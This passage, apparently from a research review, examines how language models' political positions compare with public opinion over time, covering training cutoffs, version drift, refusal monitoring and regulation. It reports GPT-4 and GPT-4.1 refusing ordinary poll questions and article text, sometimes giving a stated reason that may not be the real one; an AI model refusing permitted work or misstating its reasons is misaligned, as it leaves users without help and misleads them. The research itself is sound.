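Suppose a question has four possible answers. A model splits people equally between the first and second, while the public splits equally between the second and third. Matching the public's split requires moving everyone one step, so *W* = 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

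On 144 questions from the latest wave, which covers 66 countries and territories, GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It did not score especially well for China. Liu and colleagues suspect that the amount of English and Spanish text online explains much of this pattern, although scores for Slovakia and Mongolia were also high.

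They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with a simple alternative, the average of all countries' answers. The average matched most countries' answers better than the model did, particularly for developing countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. Asking the model questions in a country's own language usually improved its match. Its score for China, for example, rose from 0.817 in English to 0.850 in Chinese.

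To compare periods, Liu and colleagues used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three survey waves, which ran from 2005 to 2009, 2010 to 2014 and 2017 to 2022. The models' answers matched the latest wave best. They suggest this is because the people who rate models' answers hold contemporary views, and because mobile internet and social media have made recent opinion more plentiful online.

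Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers' choice of countries makes this result more likely. For each model, they kept only the countries for which it did about as well as the worldwide average on the latest wave, and they dropped models with fewer than five such countries. Some of those countries may have fitted well partly by chance. That chance fit would not carry over to the earlier waves, so their scores would tend to be lower there even if the model's answers did not reflect any particular period.

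The test also can't show what happens after a cutoff, because it includes no survey from after the newer models' training data ended. The survey waves are too far apart to detect a lag of a year or two. A model that reflected opinion in 2018 and one that reflected opinion in 2022 would probably both match the latest wave best.

### Candidates in the 2024 American election

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses an archive of questions that other researchers put to models almost every day in 2024. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The paper compares these predictions with five opinion polls from between July and October.

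All nine model setups with usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, some 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well over 80 per cent. The errors for Trump were smaller. Predictions were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, but above the other three.

Web search did not consistently improve the predictions. The errors persisted in seven-day averages, so they did not come from just a few bad days. Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for several days before changing it.

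Parikh and colleagues point out that models had a decade of text about Trump as a politician and much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, nine months before Harris entered the race. But her ratings rose after she became the candidate, so an old cutoff alone should have made the model's estimates of them too low, not too high. Training text that over-represents her supporters would better explain the overestimate, as would a tendency to describe little-known candidates favorably.

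The comparison is also inexact, because the models predicted the answers of people who voted, while three of the five polls covered all adults. Several models refused to give figures for one or both candidates, and those that answered may have been more overconfident. The errors for Harris are too large for these problems to fully explain, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of time.

### Kinds of outdated political answer

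An outdated answer can be wrong about a fact, or it can be factually correct but describe a political dispute that has since changed. Either error could affect balance, as the examples below show.

| What has changed | An outdated answer | Effect on balance |
|---|---|---|
| An office-holder | Names the previous minister | Credits or blames the wrong party |
| A law | Quotes a limit that no longer applies | Makes a new policy look radical |
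| A party's position | Calls US Republicans the party of free trade, despite their turn to tariffs | Misrepresents the party's current supporters |
| A term | Uses "woke" without recognising its use as a political insult | Sounds hostile or sympathetic by accident |
| A settled question | Describes abortion as a constitutional right in the US, although the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022 | Leaves out a live dispute |

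Office-holders are the easiest to test because each question has one right answer. Phan and Nguyen cite a study of four open base models by Hossain and colleagues. In 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the changes of office studied, a model gave the previous holder a higher probability than the new one, although it could still recall the new one. Adding a date to the prompt corrected this in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases.

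Outdated law can be harder to spot. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024. A European reader could easily take the answer for bias against regulation, when the model may simply lack the new rule. In tests on Vietnamese law, models also chose old legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025.

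Changes in parties, terms and disputes have no such answer key, and the studies of cutoffs above don't measure how often models get them wrong. These errors may still matter more for neutrality than an outdated minister's name. A user can easily look up the name, but someone who doesn't follow politics closely has no reason to suspect that a calm, well-organised summary omits a side that emerged last year.

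### Models from before 1914 and 1931

A few research teams have trained language models with much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The Ranke-4B family of models has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to classical Chinese.

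Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can therefore offend modern users. Current models become dated in the same way, but the gap between talkie's texts and the present is wide enough for anyone to notice. Levine and colleagues tested knowledge and ability rather than political positions, so their results don't show how far talkie's views are from today's centre.

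Keeping a model within its period is hard even when its cutoff is decades old. Talkie can produce some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations because later material got past its filters. Post-training also adds modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and after this training an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those in a web article.

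Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents. The answers could contain only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Some of the passages came from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B showed little difference between periods.

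Still, the political centre of this training text would differ from that of the public in 1913, because almost 98 per cent of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library and most of it dates from the nineteenth century.

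## Do models change politically after release?

Most people use a named product, and the company behind it can replace the underlying model or change the software around the model without changing the product's name. Either change can move *m*, the model's position, while the public's centre stays where it was.

### What can change under one name

The most obvious cause is that companies replace their models. ChatGPT has run on a succession of models, and even a name like GPT-4o can cover several versions. Companies save each version as a checkpoint, a dated copy of the model's weights, and a firm that requests "gpt-4o" gets whichever checkpoint the name currently points to. In early October 2024, that name switched from a checkpoint dated May 13 to one dated August 6 (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*).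 Firms can often avoid such a switch by requesting a dated checkpoint, but people using a chat app usually can't.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes several less visible causes of change. A company may retrain a model slightly without announcing it, and companies don't always disclose changes to their system prompts. A model with web search can answer differently because the web has changed. Many products also have guardrails, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies, and a company can adjust these without changing the model. Many chatbots now store details about their users, so two people can get different answers on the same day.

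Companies can have political reasons to make such changes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recommends that developers revisit their fine-tuning and strengthen their guardrails to address accusations of political skew. Governments also apply pressure. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced a new emphasis on "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after the change of US administration. That July, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values". A change of government can therefore affect a model through company policy long before it affects the training data, even if public opinion has not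 moved the same way.

### Comparing one version with the next

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model answered 97.6 per cent of them in March but only 22.1 per cent in June. In March, for example, it predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, but in June it called the question subjective and said it had no personal opinions.

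GPT-3.5 still answered almost everything in June, but 27 per cent of its answers had changed since March. Chance explains only a small part of this, because running the same version twice changed 2.8 per cent of answers for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Neither result shows a move to the left or right, because refusals give no position to compare and the changed answers could have gone in both directions equally.

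*"Turning Right"?* (2025) examined whether ChatGPT's political views had moved in a particular direction, using more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass Test on successive versions. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, the researchers, from Peking University and Renmin University, found that newer versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further right on economic and social issues. All the versions remained on the libertarian left. The shift was not directly linked to changes in the training datasets. This suggests that post-training or some other part of the system was responsible, but does not identify the cause.

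Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the same test 100 times each on March 2023 checkpoints of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social one, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4 was more than a point closer to the middle on both axes.

Part of this difference may come from milder answers rather than different opinions. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 3 per cent, yet both agreed, strongly or otherwise, with about 37 per cent of the statements. These figures are weak evidence because they appear to include runs in which the models played assigned political roles. But if a questionnaire gives strong answers more weight, a left-leaning model that stops giving them will score further to the right, even if it takes the same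 side on every statement.

The same group later extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, collected 4,000 answers and found that newer versions appeared less left-leaning. They also propose a general framework for such comparisons:

1. Fix each version by its dated identifier, so that it can't change during the study.
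2. Put position statements to it using several different prompts.
3. Test whether the differences between versions are larger than chance would produce.
4. Compare the results with those of other questionnaires, and check how the model responds to assigned political roles.

Fixing the version makes it clear which models the researchers are comparing. But their results may not apply to the chat app, where a new system prompt or guardrail can change the answers while the dated checkpoint stays the same.

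The direction of a change can also depend on the language of the test. In tests by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-4o scored to the right of GPT-3.5 on economics in English but to its left in Spanish. They point out that studies of political drift typically assume language makes no difference.

### Daily questions during the 2024 election

Cen and colleagues questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024, to find changes between releases, which comparing versions can't reveal. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 variations, for example with "I am a Democrat" added at the start. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, this produced more than 16 million responses.

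Some of the questions had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. Others had answers that could change with the news, such as who would win. Most of the models had no web access, so any lasting change in their answers had to come from the model, the company's service or the researchers' own software.

To compare thousands of free-text replies, Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each reply was from the average reply to the same question. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the distance is:

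distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A lasting change in a model's replies appears as a step on a graph of the distances over time.

The results changed abruptly on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The last change coincides with the switch between GPT-4o checkpoints, but the other two have no known explanation. The September 3 change appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had fixed to a dated version. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have both altered several models on the same day. The researchers changed which Perplexity model they used at about that date, so another change in their own software might be the common cause.

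The changes in wording were mostly mild. After September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often began with an apology when it declined to predict the vote. On September 24, it stopped describing Kamala Harris's predicted rating as "net unfavorable" and instead referred to her challenges in public perception. The distances show that replies changed, but not whether they moved left or right.

Web search made some answers less stable. Before September 15, Gemini 1.0 Pro with search answered that polls showed more confidence in Harris than in Donald Trump on the economy. Over the next few days, it sometimes answered that most voters preferred Harris and sometimes that they were split. Without search, it referred only to an unnamed Democratic candidate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers limited reply length to save money, and many models with search reached the limit before answering.

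### A small movement to the right

The longest series of political measurements comes from Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*. They asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. They based the questions on real changes in regulation rather than on a general questionnaire.

The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right over the period. The size of the shift varied by topic and model, and it often coincided with the release of a new version. This suggests that replacing the model accounts for much of the shift, although a company may change its system prompt or guardrails at the same time.

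Nogueira and colleagues also found that the models hedged more over time. If their earlier answers leaned left, more hedging alone could have moved them towards the middle, and so to the right. One could check whether answers that had leaned right moved left over the same weeks.

### Thirty days of judging presidents

A more recent experiment shows how hedging can affect political scores. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbot set-ups in ordinary chat apps: Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, they scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on Americans, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

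Drift here means the average difference between scores for the same item on days that are *d* days apart. If *v*(*t*) is the score on day *t*, then:

drift(*d*) = average of |*v*(*t* + *d*) − *v*(*t*)|

Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it measures how much the scores changed but not in which direction. If one action's score rises by a point and another's falls by a point, the drift is 1 although the average score hasn't moved.

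Two runs of the same set-up on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs a day apart differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. For every set-up except Mistral, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap increased from one day to 25. At 25 days it was 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the typical difference between two companies' chatbots on the same day. For Mistral, the difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its service.

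This is good evidence that chatbots' judgements of past events are fairly stable over a month, but it doesn't show how they respond to new ones. The latest action on the list, the US intervention in Venezuela, dates from January 2026. The self-reported training cutoffs were the end of May 2026 for Opus 5 and usually January 2026 for Sonnet 5, so nearly all the actions came before them. Vasilyev mentions web search as a possible source of drift but doesn't state whether it was on, so readers can't tell how much of the drift came from the models and how much from new search results.

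Scores can be stable without being neutral. On average, Barack Obama's actions scored +2.65, Joe Biden's +2.04, and Donald Trump's −0.67 in his first term and −2.95 in his second. Every set-up ranked the administrations in this order. The prompt asked for an assessment of the evidence rather than a political opinion, so the ranking does not by itself prove bias, but many Republicans would dispute the ranking.

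Vasilyev also identified three changes in the services themselves.

| Service | Dates in 2026 | What a user could notice | Change in the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, both settings | Five days from September 15 to 21 | Nothing | Zero scores rose to 8% and 14% of the total, from at most 2.5%, and confidence fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days from September 18 to 24 | A later training cutoff, if they asked for it | Comments grew 16% longer and reforms scored lower, but scores for actions barely changed |
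| Mistral | From September 27 | A renamed option, and another that disappeared | Average size of action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence fell |

The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the experiment, so the cause remains unknown. Mistral was moving users to a new version of its app that no longer stated which model it ran on.

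In the Opus and Mistral episodes, the scores shrank towards zero by roughly a quarter. If every score shrank by exactly a quarter, the difference between the averages for Obama and for Trump's second term would fall from 5.6 points to 4.2. Someone who tracked only that difference might conclude that the model had moved right, even though no action's score had changed from good to bad or from bad to good.

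### Changes in what models refuse

A company can also change which political texts a model will reproduce, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to detect such changes. About every two weeks, the system sends GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of Wikipedia articles with the instruction "repeat after me" and records refusals. The 3,121 articles cover 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers used the same version of each article every time, so a change in refusals can't come from an edit to Wikipedia.

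In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. Refusal rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1's then reached 30 per cent. Metaxa, who also worked on AI Watchman, and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later.

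These percentages depend on very few articles. GPT-5's rise to 20 per cent came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The results also vary by chance. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the article "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular checks. With a 75 per cent chance of refusal, two checks will give different results 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5 per cent of the time, even if nothing has changed.

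The same test on the article "Abortion" produced 88 explicit refusals in 100 attempts, and Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on the subject probably did increase. That is plausible, but they ran these repeated tests only after the rise, so they have no equally careful measurement from before it. The cause is even less certain. Texas legislators passed a bill restricting abortion pills that same week, but OpenAI announced no related policy change, and the reason stated in GPT-5's refusals was dangerous medical detail.

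Some refusals may become more common because a model gets older. GPT-4.1 sometimes declined to repeat text about 2024 and 2025 on the grounds that it could not verify future events. It repeated other recent articles, so the stated reason may not be the real one. If that is the real reason, the model will refuse current political text more often as time passes, even if the company doesn't update it.

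### Is a model that moves right closer to the public?

These studies measure changes in the model but not in the public's centre, so a model's move to the right could widen the neutrality gap or close it. The table combines Gallup's figures for American opinion on immigration with a hypothetical model that moves 0.10 to the right each time.

| Period | Public's centre | Model's position | Neutrality gap |
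|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | +0.15 to +0.39 | −0.20 to −0.10 | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| 2024–2025 | +0.39 to +0.04 | −0.20 to −0.10 | −0.59 to −0.14 |
| 2025–2026 | +0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 to +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.12 |

In the first period, the model moves right but the public moves right faster, so the model ends up further to the public's left. In the second, the gap nearly closes, mostly because the public moves left. In the third, a model that was close to the centre moves away from it. A headline that a chatbot had "moved right" would be accurate in all three cases, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the chatbot had become more neutral.

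People can also mistake a shift in public opinion for a change in the model. If a chatbot seems further left than it did a year ago, the model may have moved left, or the public may have moved right while the model stayed the same. If the model uses live search, both can change at once, because a shift in opinion changes the news and polls it retrieves.

None of these repeated-measurement studies compared the models' positions with the public's over the same period. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used questions from opinion polls, but compared the two versions of each model only with each other. Parikh and colleagues compared polls with some of the 2024 election answers that Cen and colleagues had collected, but those answers were predictions of how voters would rate the candidates, not the models' own positions.

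## Should a neutral model follow public opinion when it shifts?

When public opinion shifts, a developer could adjust the model to match at once, wait to see whether the change lasts, hold the model to principles that don't depend on polls, or let users choose whose views count as the reference. These policies concern questions of value, and questions of fact need separate treatment.

### Facts, values and polls

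OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should follow the best scientific evidence when a user asks whether the Earth is flat. But if a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

A shift in public opinion doesn't change the right answer to a factual question. If the share of people who believe that a vaccine causes some disease rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the evidence about the vaccine stays the same. A model should still report the new figure accurately when someone asks what people believe.

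Many political questions mix fact and value. Whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs is a factual question with disputed evidence, while whether to accept some job losses for higher pay is a question of value. If a model gives a single verdict on raising the minimum wage and that verdict later changes, users can't tell whether new research or a new poll caused the change.

### Following the current public

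The case for following current public opinion is democratic. Voters are entitled to change their minds, and a company that keeps its model at the old centre favours the side that has lost ground. OpenAI's stated goal for an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and a model that lags behind public opinion may shape people's views to some extent.

The main objection is that the public can be badly wrong. In the United States in 1850, slavery was legal in 15 of the 31 states, and Congress was arguing mainly about whether to let it spread to new western territories. If a developer had trained a model on the newspapers, sermons and congressional speeches of the time, a balanced answer on slavery would have covered the arguments for and against its expansion, with some compromise in the middle. The model could have had a neutrality gap of zero even if it put immediate abolition at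 the edge of the range or left it out.

A defender of following public opinion can reply that the developer should have counted enslaved people as part of the public. These 3.2 million people, about 14 per cent of the population, could not vote, and several Southern states banned teaching them to read, so almost none of the training text would have come from them. But including them would not have been enough. Suppose 0 stands for abolition and 1 for unlimited expansion of slavery, and the average free person was at 0.6. If every enslaved person was at 0, the average for the whole population would still be 0.86 × 0.6, or about 0.52. A model that followed this average would give enslaved people's views their full numerical weight and still treat their freedom as negotiable.

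### Following with a delay

A developer could follow the public slowly, so that brief swings hardly count. One simple rule moves the model a fraction *k* of the way towards the latest centre at each update:

new position = old position + *k* × (latest centre − old position)

The table applies three policies to Gallup's figures for American opinion on immigration, which moved right until 2024 and then back. Each model starts at the 2021 centre of −0.02. If a policy requires updates, the developer makes them once a year using the previous year's poll.

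| Policy | Gap in 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the latest poll (*k* = 1) | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.24 | +0.35 | +0.06 | 0.16 |
| Move halfway (*k* = 0.5) | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.29 | +0.20 | +0.16 | 0.18 |
| Never move (*k* = 0) | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.41 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The averages are too similar to favour any policy, but the delay reduces the largest gap to 0.29, compared with 0.35 for the model that matched each poll and 0.41 for the one that never moved.

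A model that never updates its position does much worse when a change in public opinion lasts. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. A model that moved halfway toward current opinion each year would settle about 1.7 / 0.5 = 3.4 points behind the public, while one fixed in 1996 would end up 44 points behind. A moderate delay therefore keeps a model close to the public when opinion changes slowly, and it limits how far off the model is when opinion swings back.

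A delay in following public opinion also gives some protection against manufactured shifts, such as those caused by the planted text that Stray warns about. A campaign that lasts a few months may end before it has much effect on the model, though a long enough one can outlast any delay.

Delaying a model's response to a shift in public opinion favours the status quo. The delay applies to left and right alike, but people who have just persuaded the public have to wait, while their opponents keep an advantage in the model's answers that they have lost among voters. A developer can reduce this unfairness by delaying only changes to the model's default framing and to the space it gives each view. The model can still report a new law or poll immediately.

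### Holding to fixed principles

OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception to neutrality for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. The Spec also rules out "false neutrality" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The strongest argument for fixed principles is that the model's answer would stay the same even if a poll showed renewed support for slavery.

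But fixed principles are also written at a particular time. For an American developer in 1850, the obvious choice would have been the US Constitution, which then required the return of people who had escaped from slavery into another state. A model that followed it would have been no better on this point than one that followed the voters. OpenAI could write its rule about slavery only because opponents of slavery had already won the moral argument.

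One German benchmark already uses a constitution as the reference for a model's values. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for choosing language models for public administration, developed at Bundesdruckerei, a company owned by the German federal government. It evaluated 39 models on ten German-language datasets. Most of the criteria concern matters such as summarising documents, energy use and invented facts, but one, on politics and values, assesses whether a model's values match those of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, and whether the model knows the positions of German parties.

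This design takes its values from the constitution and treats party positions as facts that a model should get right, rather than measuring neutrality by a midpoint between parties. This suits its purpose because the Basic Law binds German officials regardless of the polls. Dalerci and colleagues also point out that an American test's questions about American civics remain irrelevant to German civil servants even when translated into German.

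Even so, a constitution's meaning can change while its principles stay in force. In 1957, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban on sex between men as compatible with the Basic Law. Parliament repealed what remained of the ban in 1994, and few German judges would defend the ruling now. A benchmark built on constitutional values needs a reference date for how people interpret those values, as well as for the party positions it tests.

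Principles also conflict. In the abortion debate, one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a right to bodily autonomy, so requiring a model to respect human rights doesn't settle what it should say. Defenders of fixed principles can reasonably reply that a short list of exceptions can cover slavery and genocide without settling every dispute, but most political questions would still need one of the other policies.

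### Letting the user choose

If users choose the country and year whose opinion serves as the reference, a company doesn't have to pick one public for everyone. A historian could ask for the range of opinion in 1975. The Model Spec already lets users and developers change the viewpoint of an answer.

Users and developers may want different things, however. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows such instructions in other firms' products, but it wants stricter limits in ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

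The more common worry is that users will choose whatever agrees with them. This is a strong objection to letting them choose the conclusion, but a weaker one to letting them choose the reference public and date. Someone who selects "Norway, 2026" will still read views they dislike, because Norwegians disagree with one another.

User choice can't entirely replace the other policies, because anyone who makes no choice still gets a default. The most defensible default is probably to follow the evidence on factual questions, hold fixed positions on a short list of moral questions, and follow public opinion after a delay on everything else.

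### Who sets the reference in practice

An executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025 requires the models the US government buys to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) defines neutrality as not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only government purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

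The order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and doesn't specify which public's opinion, or from what date, would define the middle. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with this ideology. These labels carry moral judgements, but they also cover claims that researchers can test, such as whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race. A model can't be truth-seeking about those claims if it treats the whole subject as dogma.

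The government and the developer agree on at least one case. The order criticises a model for saying that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The Model Spec includes nearly the same question and requires a plain "Yes", meaning that misgendering would be acceptable in that case.

The White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued guidance for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) kept both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the definition of neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They may ask vendors for bias test results and for details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

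The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned this guidance into a contract clause. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must check compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If they don't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment.

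The annual check could catch a model that has fallen behind, but the clause doesn't specify whose politics to check it against. The clause also has no exception like OpenAI's for slavery and genocide, so read literally, it would require neutrality towards the view that genocide is justified, which its drafters surely did not intend.

These rules are still developing. Will (2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, including its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA then issued contract language ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language incorporated some of the public comments and was due to take effect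 on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month the Pentagon issued its own procurement guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

China goes further and regulates what public chatbots may say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, include the rule on "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. The state sets this reference point, and a shift in public opinion doesn't change it. It also conflicts with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI counts it as a violation, for example, if a model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or leaves it out of a history of the square.

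In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act is likely to stop a model from nudging users' political texts in one direction.

Developers decide what the law leaves open, sometimes in a single line of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. They gave Grok 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and classified the 1,170 statements it wrote in response. Grok backed the stance of anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the difference came from one of X's four guidelines, which tells Grok to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

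Companies also change how they describe their aims. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal. A spokesperson described the removal as streamlining (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025)). The company still calls objectivity a goal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the Model Spec but mentions no change to the spec's neutrality rules.

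### When models move the public

Every policy of following public opinion assumes that the model doesn't influence that opinion. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether ordinary, accurate summaries can shift it. They asked 1,912 people, a sample resembling the US population, to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of minorities in universities. Participants read either Wikipedia's text, GPT-4o's default summary, or a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or conservative framing.

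Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The table compares each group's average with that of the Wikipedia readers. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
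| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summary's effect was small (*d* = 0.14). If the answers followed a bell curve, about 56 per cent of its readers would be to the left of the average Wikipedia reader, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summary had no significant effect in any group. The liberal framing moved all three groups, while the conservative framing significantly moved only conservatives.

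The experiment shows that GPT-4o's default text left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's text did. Wikipedia may have its own slant, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o moved readers away from a neutral point. The events were also obscure, and Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that using well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell suggests that modest effects could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, but the experiment can't test this because participants gave their opinions right after reading.

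Some evidence that bias accumulates comes from outside politics. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI systems.

### A model of the feedback

Small effects could also grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that models slant the posts they edit, even when told to preserve the meaning. A Gemma 3 model moved posts towards support on every topic tested except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system edits posts before people read them.

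In the simplest version, the AI pulls each post a fraction *k* of the way towards its own neutral point, *ν*. People give a weight *λ* to their original opinion and the rest to what they read. Let *x* be the average original opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the public's average eventually shifts by:

shift = (1 − *λ*) × *k* × (*ν* − *x*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*) × *k*)

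A model exactly at the public's centre has *ν* = *x*, so it doesn't move the average, though it does make people's posts look more alike. The trouble starts when opinion changes and the model doesn't. Suppose the public's average was 0.4, where the developer set *ν*, and events then move people's original opinions to an average of 0.6. With *λ* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, the feedback works like this:

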